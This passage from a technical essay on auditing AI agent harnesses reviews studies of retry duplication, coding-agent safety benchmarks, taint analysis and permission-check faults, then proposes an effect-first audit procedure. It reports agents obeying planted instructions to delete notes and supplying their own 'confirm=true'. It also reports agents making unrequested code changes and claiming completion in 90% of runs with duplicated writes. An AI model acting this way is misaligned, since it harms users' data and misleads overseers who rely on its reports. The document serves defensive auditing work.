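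In *TwinCheck*, Dai and Huang (2026) used a stronger design and a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol. They recorded an agent's run, then replayed exactly the same responses and actions until their checker replaced one action with another. Any difference in the outcome must come from the replacement and what followed it. Over 159 tasks, success rose from 45.3% to 58.5%. The checker turned 21 failing runs into successes and didn't cause any successful runs to fail.

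The gain came from fixing one kind of mistake. In all 37 rescued runs, across these tasks and a further set, the agent had undone a successful step in controlling a vehicle although the user hadn't asked it to. A fixed rule found the unwanted action and deleted it. A language model then judged whether the replacement was better, but it approved all 71, so it filtered out nothing. The experiment is good evidence that one unwanted write can turn success into failure and that a simple rule in the harness can sometimes catch it, but it provides little evidence about other mistakes.

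Stopping a bad action also doesn't guarantee that the agent finishes the job. If the shop's permission check blocks a refund to the wrong customer, the right customer still hasn't received the money. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) studied this trade-off with τ-bench.

### When the confirmation gets lost

In UndoBench, Sah and colleagues tested what happens when a change succeeds but the agent never receives confirmation, whereas in τ-bench the agent is normally told what its tools did. They ran each workflow twice from the same starting point, once normally and once with the confirmation lost. The workflows included renewing a subscription, copying a stored file and paging an engineer. They checked both the final state and a record of every change along the way, so a second charge counted as a duplicate even if the agent later refunded it.

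The main study had 2,880 such pairs. Agents completed 83.5% of the normal runs, but when they had completed the normal run, they recovered from the lost confirmation only 46.7% of the time. A third of the pairs used simple retrying, in which the harness resends a failed request up to three times. This duplicated the effect in 53.3% of trials.

Another third used idempotency keys. In UndoBench, the harness computes each key from the task, the tool's name and the arguments, so a repeated request carries the same key as the original. When a service that supports keys receives the same key again, it returns the stored result instead of repeating the change.

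The key has no effect if the service does not support it. Only three of the twelve services in the main study supported keys, and on those three, agents using keys recovered every time and duplicated nothing. Three others prevented duplicates in other ways. The version-control system Git, for instance, refuses to create a release tag that already exists. On five of the remaining six services, sending the request again duplicated the effect in all 400 trials, with or without a key. Across all twelve, keys therefore lowered the duplicate rate only from 53.3% to 45.4%.

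Two of the workflows had irreversible effects because they sent messages. With keys, agents recovered in every trial of the one whose service recognised repeats, but in no trial of the other, which lacked this feature. A reviewer who knows that an action is irreversible can judge how bad a duplicate would be, but whether one occurs depends on how the service handles repeats.

Keys can also block a legitimate request. Because Sah and colleagues compute the key from the arguments, two identical requests within a task count as one. Suppose both $40 lamps in a customer's order arrive broken. If the shop's refund tool sends only the order number and the amount, the second refund looks like a repeat of the first, and the customer gets $40 instead of $80. Adding each lamp's item number to the request would solve this.

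The main study used two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B, both far behind current systems. Sah and colleagues then repeated it with two commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2. The commercial models did no better, recovering 21.5% of the time with simple retrying and 33.2% with keys. When every service supported keys, recovery rose to 97.2%, and most of the remaining failures came from empty or invalid model replies.

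Recovery also depended on when the failure occurred. If the request failed before reaching the service, simple retrying with the commercial models recovered 78.4% of the time and caused no duplicates in workflows the agent could normally complete. If the failure came halfway through a change, neither retrying nor using keys worked on any of the four workflows tested. A key identifies a repeated request but can't restore a half-finished job. Checking the service before retrying worked on only one of the four, a software deployment.

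The study has many runs but only twelve workflows, each repeated twenty times, so it can't show how agents would do on other workflows. Recovery in the main study was about 11 points higher overall with keys, but with so few workflows, that difference isn't statistically distinguishable from zero. The effect of keys is still obvious on the three services that support them.

### What current models do when they can check first

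With simple retrying in UndoBench, the harness resends the request by itself, so the model has little chance to use its judgment. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) let the model decide whether to resend the request. The experiment covered 25,930 runs with nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Its six simulated services included billing, email and software deployment.

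After a lost confirmation, the six strongest models duplicated the change in 0.5% of runs. They usually checked whether it had gone through before retrying. Two weaker models checked less reliably and duplicated the change in 18% of runs. When Li switched on automatic retries in the software below the model, the duplicate rate over all the faults tested rose from about 27% to 50%, because the software sent the second request before the model could check. This probably explains much of the gap between Li's results and UndoBench's. Gemini 3.8 Flash, which was tested in both studies, duplicated the effect in 66% of UndoBench trials with simple retrying. In Li's experiment, when the model controlled retries, it did so in 14% of the cases where a lookup could have shown whether the change had gone through.

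A lookup can't always show whether a request went through. Suppose the shop's refund request times out, and the model checks the payment company's list of refunds and finds nothing. Either the request never arrived, or the company is still processing it, and the lookup returns the same result in both cases. Sending the request again would refund the customer twice if the first request is still being processed, but not sending it would leave the customer without a refund if the first never arrived. Li proves that no amount of checking can guarantee exactly one refund without a known limit on how long a request can take.

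When a request was still in progress, the strongest models duplicated the change in 56% of runs. When the network delivered a request twice, the rate was 74%, because no error prompted the models to look up whether the change had already been made. The rate for requests in progress varied widely by model, from 25% for GPT-6 Astra to 84% for the much older GPT-4.1, but for requests delivered twice it was 74% or 75% for eight of the nine models. Offering keys on every write lowered the duplicate rate from 28% to 4%, because the models attached keys almost every time a service accepted them.

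Waiting is a good alternative if the delay is short and predictable. When every delayed request took 90 seconds, a harness that waited two minutes before checking succeeded 99% of the time. When delays varied between 40 seconds and two hours, waiting up to an hour succeeded 84% of the time and took 50 simulated minutes per run. Having the harness attach keys succeeded 94% of the time and took a minute and a half.

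Being able to check a write can even make duplicates more likely. The strongest models duplicated 13% of the writes they could not check and about 30% of those they could. They usually asked a human operator when they had no lookup, but often trusted an out-of-date list when they had one. However, the simulated operator always knew the correct answer, and a real shop clerk might not.

Li also tested whether models take more care when a mistake would be permanent. After an ambiguous error, they repeated an irreversible write without checking first in 9.6% of runs, compared with 6.3% for a reversible one. The difference may be due to chance, but the shop has no reason from these results to expect the model to be more careful when it sends an email. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task, so a reviewer who relied on the agent's own reports would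 miss most of these errors.

The services were simulated, and each task included an instruction to do everything exactly once. Without that instruction, duplicate rates rose, mostly for the weaker models.

### Judging what coding agents leave behind

A different benchmark, also called SABER, measures harm more directly. *SABER: Benchmarking Operational Safety of LLM Coding Agents in Stateful Project Workspaces* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests 13 models on 716 tasks in isolated copies of software projects. The requests are reasonable and the danger lies in the project, whereas many earlier safety tests checked only whether a model refuses a dangerous request.

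In 289 tasks, someone has hidden malicious instructions in a file or a tool's output. In 186, nobody is attacking, but the agent can choose between a safe method and a risky shortcut, such as deleting a shared cache to free disk space. In the other 241, something in the project warns against doing what the user asked. For example, resetting a database may be routine on a developer's machine but disastrous if customers are using it, and a configuration file may show that they are.

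Excluding runs in which the model failed or refused unnecessarily without doing harm, every model caused violations in most runs, from 54.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 84.7% for DeepSeek-R1. Over all its runs, Opus 4.6's rate was about 47%. The average across models was 70% with hidden instructions, 68% with risky shortcuts and 83% with warnings. Removing the attacker therefore made almost no difference, which is a problem for a review that examines only the places where untrusted text comes in.

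Hu and colleagues attribute 47.7% of the harmful runs to a misunderstanding of the task. In these runs, the agent did the damage by running a command, but its mistake came earlier, when it misread the project or failed to look at it.

Every task contains a trap, so the violation rates don't estimate how often coding agents do damage at work. A violation doesn't always mean damage either, because the graders flag commands on a list of dangerous patterns and even unsafe recommendations, as well as harmful changes in the project. A language model can add violations that the rules missed, but can't remove any. Each violation counts once, however hard it would be to repair. Current models may do better than the ones tested, which included GPT-5.4 but nothing from the GPT-6 series.

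Newer work suggests that the problem persists. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) reports that coding agents often make changes nobody asked for while appearing to complete their tasks. They made unintended changes to the body of the code in up to 59% of cases and altered surrounding code that they should have preserved in up to 21.5%. A test that checks only whether the requested feature works would pass many of these runs. τ-bench has the opposite weakness, because a single harmless extra write can fail an otherwise good run.

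The studies appear to disagree about how much the harness matters. Hu and colleagues repeated 100 tasks with three harnesses and got average violation rates between 68% and 71%. Li found duplicate rates between 26% and 30% across four harnesses. But *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* reports that the same models behaved very differently in different agent frameworks. A likely reason is that frameworks in ordinary use have different tools, whereas Li gave every harness the same services and restricted its other tools where possible, and Hu and colleagues kept the working environment the same. If so, the shop would learn more from reviewing its own tools than from choosing a well-known harness.

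### From an agent's steps to an auditor's hours

The retry experiments give the strongest evidence on where errors matter. Sah et al. and Li changed how services handle repeated requests without changing the task or the model, and most of the duplicates disappeared. An auditor therefore has good reason to ask, for each tool that changes something, whether the remote service recognises repeated requests and whether any software below the model resends requests by itself. Answering these questions may take minutes, and the auditor can do it before deciding how to divide forty hours. The auditor can then confirm the answers by testing the retry code.

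These experiments don't supply the probability *p* in the allocation rule, because the researchers caused the faults on purpose. Suppose the shop pays 2,000 refunds a month and loses one confirmation in a thousand. If the harness always resends and the payment company doesn't recognise repeats, about two customers a month get paid twice, which costs the shop $80 at $40 per refund. The same flaw in a tool that pays suppliers could cost thousands at the same duplicate rate, so the shop still has to estimate the losses itself.

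The share of steps that change state doesn't determine the share of review time they need either. Every call the shop's agent makes, whether it reads or writes, goes through the same parser, permission check and dispatcher. If 15% of the calls change something, the code behind them could be most of the harness or a few short functions. Bad writes can also start with a failed lookup or an ignored warning, so an auditor who read only the functions that write would often find where the damage happened but not why.

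None of these studies involved auditors. To compare review plans, researchers could plant defects in copies of an agent's code, estimate the loss from each one in advance, and randomly assign teams to start from effects, from inputs, or wherever they normally would. Every team would get the same number of hours, and the best plan would be the one whose missed defects had the smallest total loss. The hard part would be deciding where to plant the defects. If the researchers put most of the damaging ones in the functions that send money and delete records, starting from effects would do best almost by construction, much as extra writes fail almost by construction in τ-bench. To avoid this, they would need to take the defects from real agent code, including those that began in a parser or a lookup, and have people who don't know the review plans estimate the losses.

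## How to carry out an audit that starts from effects

Nobody has yet compared review plans in such an experiment, so this procedure is a reasoned but untested proposal. The reviewers begin with the changes the agent could make in the world and work back to the text that could trigger them. In the shop, they begin with a deleted table of orders and may trace it back to a customer's message.

### List what the credentials allow

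A credential is a password or key that lets one program use another. The reviewers collect every credential the agent's software can read, including any left in configuration files, and list everything each one permits.

Auditors shouldn't start from the list of tools shown to the model, because it may be incomplete. *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (2026) describes faults in which a tool exists in the code but programs that connect to the server can't discover it. Searching for dangerous names isn't enough either. In *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026), Yao, Yang and colleagues used software to flag possibly destructive MCP tools from clues such as verbs in their names, labels and descriptions. In 40 projects whose tools they then listed in full, the software had missed 265 of the 319 destructive tools. It hadn't recognized about half of those 265 as tools.

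Suppose the description of the shop's cleanup job is "removes records older than five years". Its database account can delete any row or table. The configuration file with that account's credentials also contains a key to the hosting company's control panel, which can be used to erase the backups. The reviewers should therefore write that the job "can destroy every order and every backup".

The shop can reduce this danger before anyone reads the code. It can move the hosting key to a machine the agent can't reach, and give the job an account that can only read and delete rows in the orders table. The job could still delete this year's orders, because databases usually grant delete permission for a whole table, not for rows of a certain age.

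### Find the lines that act

Next, the reviewers search the code for actuation points, such as calls that change a database, send a web request, write a file or start a command. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (Cui, 2026) presents a program called AgentSecGraph that automates much of this work. It analyzed 67 agent projects in 51 minutes and found 23,866 security-sensitive operations, about 356 per project. Reviewers still have to check whether these operations are faulty.

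In the shop, the search finds two lines that delete orders, one in the cleanup job and one in an old script that programmers once used to clear test data.

The reviewers then compare these lines with the list of credentials. If an account can delete whole tables but no code does so, the shop can withdraw that permission. If the code sends text messages but no credential on the list allows it, the reviewers have missed a credential.

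### Trace each line back to its inputs

A call graph shows which functions can lead to the deletion. Reviewers also need to track data to learn which outside values can affect what gets deleted. The usual method, taint analysis, marks values from outside as untrusted and follows them through assignments and function calls. It raises a warning if a marked value reaches a dangerous call, unless a check has made the value safe or a fixed value has replaced it. Reviewers who start from effects trace the data backward, from the dangerous call to the sources of its values.

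The cleanup job deletes rows dated before a cutoff, which it computes from a number of years in the tool call. The parser takes that call from the model's reply, which can depend on anything the model has read, including a customer's message. The number of years is therefore untrusted, and the reviewers should look for whatever prevents it from being zero.

AgentSecGraph traced 41% of its operations back to an input and found a possible safeguard for 13%. Cui warns that a visible safeguard may not work. In a separate set of 22 cases with evidence from actual runs, one was a confirmed vulnerability, one was awaiting disclosure, and safeguards worked in the other 20. The set is too small to estimate a false-alarm rate, but reviewers should expect that many of these leads will not turn out to be vulnerabilities.

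Some tools go further and try to exploit the flaws they find. *VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) traces data from a tool's arguments to dangerous calls, then has a language model write requests that might trigger those calls. It sends the requests to an agent and checks whether the dangerous call runs. In 39,884 MCP server projects, it confirmed 106 previously unknown flaws. It had a false-alarm rate of 0% and missed 7.7% of flaws, while two older tools had false-alarm rates of 25% to 43% and missed 64% to 73% of flaws.

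One flaw was in Bytebot, an agent that operates a computer. Its tool for writing files inserted the file's path into a command that ran with full administrative rights. An attacker could hide a second command in the path and take control of the container Bytebot ran in. A reviewer who judged this tool by its name would have expected it only to write files.

VIPER-MCP checks for only three kinds of flaw: injected commands, forged web requests and file paths that lead outside the permitted folder. A cleanup job that accepts an age limit of zero years has none of these, so it would pass.

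Reading more of the system also reduces false alarms. *λ_A* (2026) reports that 54% of a checker's warnings were correct when it read only agents' configuration files, and 96% were correct when it also read the accompanying code.

The model remains the hardest part of the path to trace. In *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (2026), researchers gave GPT-5.5 the code, the prompt template and an example reply from another model, then asked whether an attacker's text could reach a dangerous call through that model's reply. About 69% of GPT-5.5's warnings were correct, but it found only 39% of the real cases, so the absence of a warning was weak evidence of safety.

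### Check that the code has any effect

An auditor can also trace forward, from a component to whatever it changes. In *Real Computation or Merely Naming?*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) audited 25 modules of an open-source agent whose documentation describes them in terms from cognitive science, such as "theory of mind". For each module, they asked what it computes, whether this is a real algorithm or something simpler, whether the result can change what the program does or returns, and what side effects the module has.

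In 18 of the 25 modules, the result never reached an output. Four others made only cosmetic changes to the output, such as adding a text prefix. The remaining three discarded a result, did not use most of what they had computed, or reported success for actions that hadn't happened.

Some of the useless code ran normally. One method for broadcasting messages was empty, so it would have passed a test that checked only whether it ran. A filter module was connected to four others but never called them, and emergency signals sent to it never triggered the check they were supposed to trigger.

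For a safety audit, this kind of failure matters most in the safeguards. The shop's permission check might correctly refuse a deletion, but the dispatcher might run the job anyway. Reviewers should trace the refusal to the line of code that stops the call.

Reviewers can also spend less time on modules that can't affect anything outside, but they have to check for side effects first. One of the 18 modules reset a random-number generator that the whole program shared. This changed how other modules behaved, even though nothing used the module's result.

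AI agents made the initial judgments in this audit, citing line numbers, and nobody measured how often a second reviewer would agree. Experiments on 11 of the modules didn't contradict any of the judgments. The audit covered only the code in one repository, so it couldn't rule out callers elsewhere. For example, no other function calls the shop's old test-data script, but a programmer could run it by hand, and it still contains the live database password.

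### Classify the effects and set the hours

The reviewers now record how hard each effect is to reverse, how much one call can affect, and how quickly the harm happens compared with how soon someone would notice it.

| Effect | Can the shop reverse it? | Reach of one call | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting orders | Only from a backup that nobody has tested | Every order | Seconds, and staff notice the same morning |
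| Paying a refund | Only if the customer returns the money | $50 without approval | Seconds, and staff may notice at the end of the month |
| Emailing a customer | No, once someone has read it | Anything the model has read | Seconds, and staff may notice only if someone complains |

Auditors will be unable to classify some effects with confidence. *PACE*, which proposes a way to control agents' tool calls, treats an unknown operation as unsafe if it might be irreversible. This is a sensible default for an audit too, because anyone who wants less scrutiny then has to justify it.

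The first row depends on the backup, so the shop should test the backup before dividing the remaining hours. In a restore drill, staff restore it to a separate machine with only the people and passwords they could count on in an emergency. They time the work, count the restored orders and compare a sample with the payment company's records. They also check that the cleanup job's account can't delete the backup.

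Suppose the work so far has taken ten of the forty hours. If the drill succeeds and lowers the possible loss from $1 million to $100,000, then under the earlier allocation rule the cleanup job gets six or seven of the remaining thirty hours and the refund tool gets the rest. If the drill fails, the cleanup job gets all thirty, though repairing the backup should come first. The cleanup job's hours cover every step leading to the deletion, including the parser and permission check. The refund tool also uses the parser and permission check, so reviewing them once protects both the job and the tool.

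### Break each safeguard on purpose

Reading code shows what its author intended to happen when something goes wrong. Fault injection, which means causing failures deliberately, shows what does happen. The shop can run these tests on a copy of its database:

| Part of the cleanup path | Fault | A good result |
|---|---|---|
| Permission check | The request comes from a customer's conversation, or the check times out | The harness refuses the call |
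| Argument validation | The age limit is missing, zero, negative or in days instead of years | The job deletes nothing |
| Retry code | The connection drops halfway through the deletion | A second attempt deletes only what the first should have |
| Restore code | New orders arrive during the restoration | The old orders return and the new ones survive |

*When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) found faults in the permission checks of real agents. Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, treated every failure of its policy check as an approval. Skyvern, which automates web browsing, computed a refusal that its dispatcher never read. Across the programs in the study, 82% of the places that called a language model had checks both before and after the call, but only 5.3% met all the requirements for that call. An audit that counts checks without testing them can therefore miss such faults.

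Argument validation often covers less than its name suggests. According to *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026), LangChain, a popular toolkit for building agents, usually checks that arguments have the right form but doesn't, by default, check whether policy allows their values. An age limit of zero is a valid number, so this check would let it through.

The right retry test depends on how the job selects records. If it deletes everything before a fixed date, running it twice does no extra harm, but if it deletes the oldest 10,000 rows, a second run deletes another 10,000. Reviewers should also check for a limit on how often the model itself can call the job. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) looks for loops that can repeat costly or state-changing actions without an effective limit, and argues that earlier analysis tools don't specifically check for them.

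### Record what nobody reviewed

The final report should list every effect from the first step, including those that got no review time. For the cleanup job, it might record that reviewers read the path from the model's reply to the deletion and ran all four tests. It should add that they didn't examine the hosting company's restoration service, and that the shop removed the password from the old script instead of having the script reviewed. Someone with authority over the shop's money should sign to accept the remaining risk.

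The audit should also ensure that the shop can investigate later mistakes. Nian and colleagues note that one missing field can make a rule impossible to check. If the shop requires approval before every deletion but its logs have no field for approvals, nobody can tell from the logs whether the agent followed the rule. The logs should also include arguments, refused calls and retries, since a deletion that follows two refusals needs a closer look than one that a clerk approved immediately. In a test by Nian and colleagues, checking each action before it ran and keeping a tamper-evident record added a median of only 8.3 milliseconds.

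### When one tool can do everything

Suppose a developer replaces the shop's four tools with a single tool that runs any command. Every path now leads to the same function, and a reviewer who reads that function learns very little about what the agent might do. Sun and colleagues leave such tools out of their search because the tools are meant to run arbitrary commands.

The list of credentials is still useful, because a command can only do what its account, files and network connections allow. Reviewers should examine those restrictions as carefully as a tool's code, and classify the tool by the worst effect they permit. If the command tool can read the database password, it belongs in the same class as the cleanup job.

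A better solution is to take the password away from the command tool and keep deletion in a separate function with its own checks. The agent loses some flexibility, but reviewers get a short piece of code they can test.

A browser tool is harder to handle because the actuation point may be on another company's website. If the agent is logged in to the payment company's site as an administrator, one click could refund any amount. The shop can't review that site's code, but it can give the agent an account with a low refund limit, or no account at all.

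### Labels that come from the tool's author

Besides the read-only hint, MCP has labels for whether a tool is destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether the tool deals with outside systems. These could make it quicker to classify effects, but Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the July 2026 specification, requires programs to treat all of MCP's labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. If a tool has no labels, the protocol's defaults are that it can make destructive changes and that repeating a call isn't safe.

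Even an honest label may not give reviewers the information they need. In the Model Context Protocol's blog post on the labels, "destructive" means the opposite of "additive". Sending an email adds a message and erases nothing, so an email tool's developer could fairly label it non-destructive, although nobody can take back what the recipient has read.

The labels also have little effect in practice. Yao and colleagues examined 41 open-source applications and toolkits that run agents. In 39 of them, marking a tool as destructive did not change how the default settings handled the call. The protocol's maintainers are still discussing whether to let labels change between calls, which would help with a command tool that reads a file in one call and deletes it in the next.

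Any rule that gives some code more scrutiny also gives developers a reason to make that code look like code that gets less. A developer in a hurry might rename `delete_orders` to `archive_orders` and describe it as routine maintenance. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) recommends that developers disclose any behavior that changes data, and that programs check a tool's description against its code before offering the tool to a model.

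Auditors are harder to fool when they check credentials and actuation points, because renaming a function doesn't change its database permissions. Someone other than a tool's author should assign its class, and reviewers should check a random sample of the low-rated tools. If 3 of 30 low-rated tools have the wrong class, a random sample of 8 has a 62% chance of including at least one of them. Developers who expect these checks have less to gain from giving a tool a misleading name.

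### Harmless steps that add up

Suppose the shop adopts the holding area suggested earlier, which makes deleting an order reversible by keeping deleted orders for a week. The shop also has a settings tool that can change the holding period, and anyone can change it back. But if the agent sets the period to zero and then runs the cleanup job, the orders are gone for good. A reviewer who classified the two tools separately would mark both as reversible and miss this.

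Some software looks for harm across several tools. *AgentRaft* (2026) looks for combinations of tools that expose too much information by building a graph of which tools can pass data to which others. It first discards pairs that never pass data between them. This is reasonable for finding leaks, but it could discard the pair of the settings tool and the cleanup job, because neither needs data from the other.

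To find actions that could cause lasting damage, the reviewers can start from the shop's means of recovery, such as the backup or the holding area. They list every action that could disable any of these, then classify those actions as if they caused the loss themselves. This takes much less time than testing every combination of tools, but it would miss harm unrelated to recovery, such as a thousand small refunds.

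Leaks need a different rule. Willison (2025) describes a proposal by Tim Kellogg to mark a tool red if it exposes the agent to untrusted text and blue if it can take a critical action. The agent then avoids using red and blue tools together. In the shop, this would keep the cleanup job out of any conversation that contains a customer's message. It wouldn't work for refunds, because the agent has to read the customer's complaint before it can pay a refund.

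### When the tool works and the model is wrong

A tool can work as written while the model makes the wrong decision, as with the deleted databases described earlier. A critic could therefore argue that reviewers should spend their time testing the model.

An experiment by Yao and colleagues supports this view. They asked agents to list some notes and delete one, then planted an instruction in the list to delete another. When the delete tool was labeled destructive but had no other protection, all 180 attempts to delete the second note succeeded. The models differed in how often they tried. GPT-4o-mini tried in all 80 of its runs, Gemma 4 in 8, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in none. *Ghost in the Agent* also found signs that stronger models stop some attacks before they reach a dangerous call.

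But the code determined what happened after a model tried to delete something. In separate runs with an ordinary request, two applications, Crush and Codex CLI, asked the user before the call reached the tool, and cancelling prevented the deletion. The shop's model can also change overnight, and results from five low-cost models facing four fixed versions of an attack are weak evidence of how the next model will handle a new attack.

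Review at the point where a system acts is good at finding three kinds of weakness that turn a bad decision into a large loss. One is a missing limit. The shop requires approval for refunds above $50, but if nothing limits the daily total, an attacker could take $40,000 through a thousand $40 refunds. Another is excess permission, such as the account that lets the cleanup job delete whole tables. The third is late confirmation. If the job erases the old backups before asking a clerk to approve the deletion, the clerk can no longer prevent all the harm by refusing.

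Code review can't find a bad decision that stays within every limit. If a customer falsely reports a broken lamp, the model may refund $40 even though the parser, permission check and refund tool all work as intended. If 3% of the shop's 2,000 monthly refunds went to such customers, it would lose $2,400 a month, or $28,800 a year, which is more than the $10,000 expected loss from defects in the refund tool. To reduce this loss, the shop has to test the model and compare its decisions with those of a good clerk.

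The critic is therefore right about frequent small losses. But a limit in the code protects better against rare large ones, such as the deletion of every order, because it holds even when the model makes a mistake that nobody thought to test for.

### How many confirmations people can handle

Requiring approval is often the easiest way to fix a dangerous path, and many agents don't require it. Yao and colleagues estimate that 90% of destructive MCP tools have no confirmation of their own beyond a label. By default, 32 of the 41 applications and toolkits don't ask for approval either. The developers of the tools and the developers of the applications and toolkits may be relying on each other to add this check. Twelve of the 16 toolkits let developers add an approval step or other check, but all 16 leave approval off by default.

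Some tools appear to require confirmation but run when the call includes `confirm=true`, which the model can supply itself. In the experiment with planted instructions, models supplied it in 127 of 169 attempts even when the instruction hadn't mentioned the setting. Reviewers should count a confirmation only if it comes from outside the model.

However, adding approval everywhere would also make users approve more harmless calls. Yao and colleagues paired a sample of destructive tools with 25 applications and found that 61% of the pairs had no enforced approval. If applications asked for approval for every tool not labeled read-only or non-destructive, this would fall to 5%. But for harmless tools that the search software had flagged, the share of pairs requiring user approval would rise from 33% to 83%.

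People stop reading approval requests when nearly all of them are harmless, a problem known as approval fatigue. If the shop's clerk behaved like the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment, the clerk would stop a request to delete the wrong orders about one time in six early on, and about one time in twenty after many routine approvals. Both rates are too low for a mistake that could cost $1 million.

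The shop should therefore save approvals for rare, serious actions and make each request easy to judge. A clerk has nothing to check in "Run cleanup job?" but would easily see the mistake in "Delete 212,000 orders, the newest from this morning?", provided the harness calculates those figures from the database instead of taking them from the model. Better still, the code could refuse to delete any order less than five years old, because that safeguard doesn't depend on anyone's attention.

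### What current guidance asks for

Much of the current guidance supports individual steps of this procedure. In its top-ten list of risks for agentic applications, OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security advice, recommends limiting how far damage can spread and checking every sensitive tool call against rules written in code, so that one fault doesn't spread through connected agents. The MCP specification requires servers to validate all inputs, control access and limit how often tools run, and these requirements apply to every tool. It recommends extra confirmation for sensitive operations.

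The guidance that comes closest to grading review by effect came out of a meeting in Singapore in May 2026, with contributions from experts from 13 countries. It recommends giving agents only the permissions they need, matching human oversight to an action's risk and reversibility, and evaluating agents more strictly before release if they have more autonomy, broader capabilities or more sensitive work. But it sets the strictness of evaluation for each agent as a whole. Under it, the shop would test its agent more thoroughly than a chatbot that can't act, but the guidance doesn't cover how to divide forty hours between the refund tool and the cleanup job.

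The EU AI Act puts more emphasis on logs and oversight. It requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically and to let people override their output or stop them, with oversight that matches the system's risk and autonomy. The Act classifies systems as high-risk mostly by their purpose, such as hiring or judging creditworthiness, so an agent that answers a shop's customers probably wouldn't qualify. Even for a high-risk system, these requirements apply to the whole system and don't set different amounts of code review for its log viewer and its deletion tool. The US military standard's software matrix is still a closer model for the shop than any of this newer guidance, because it grades each function separately.
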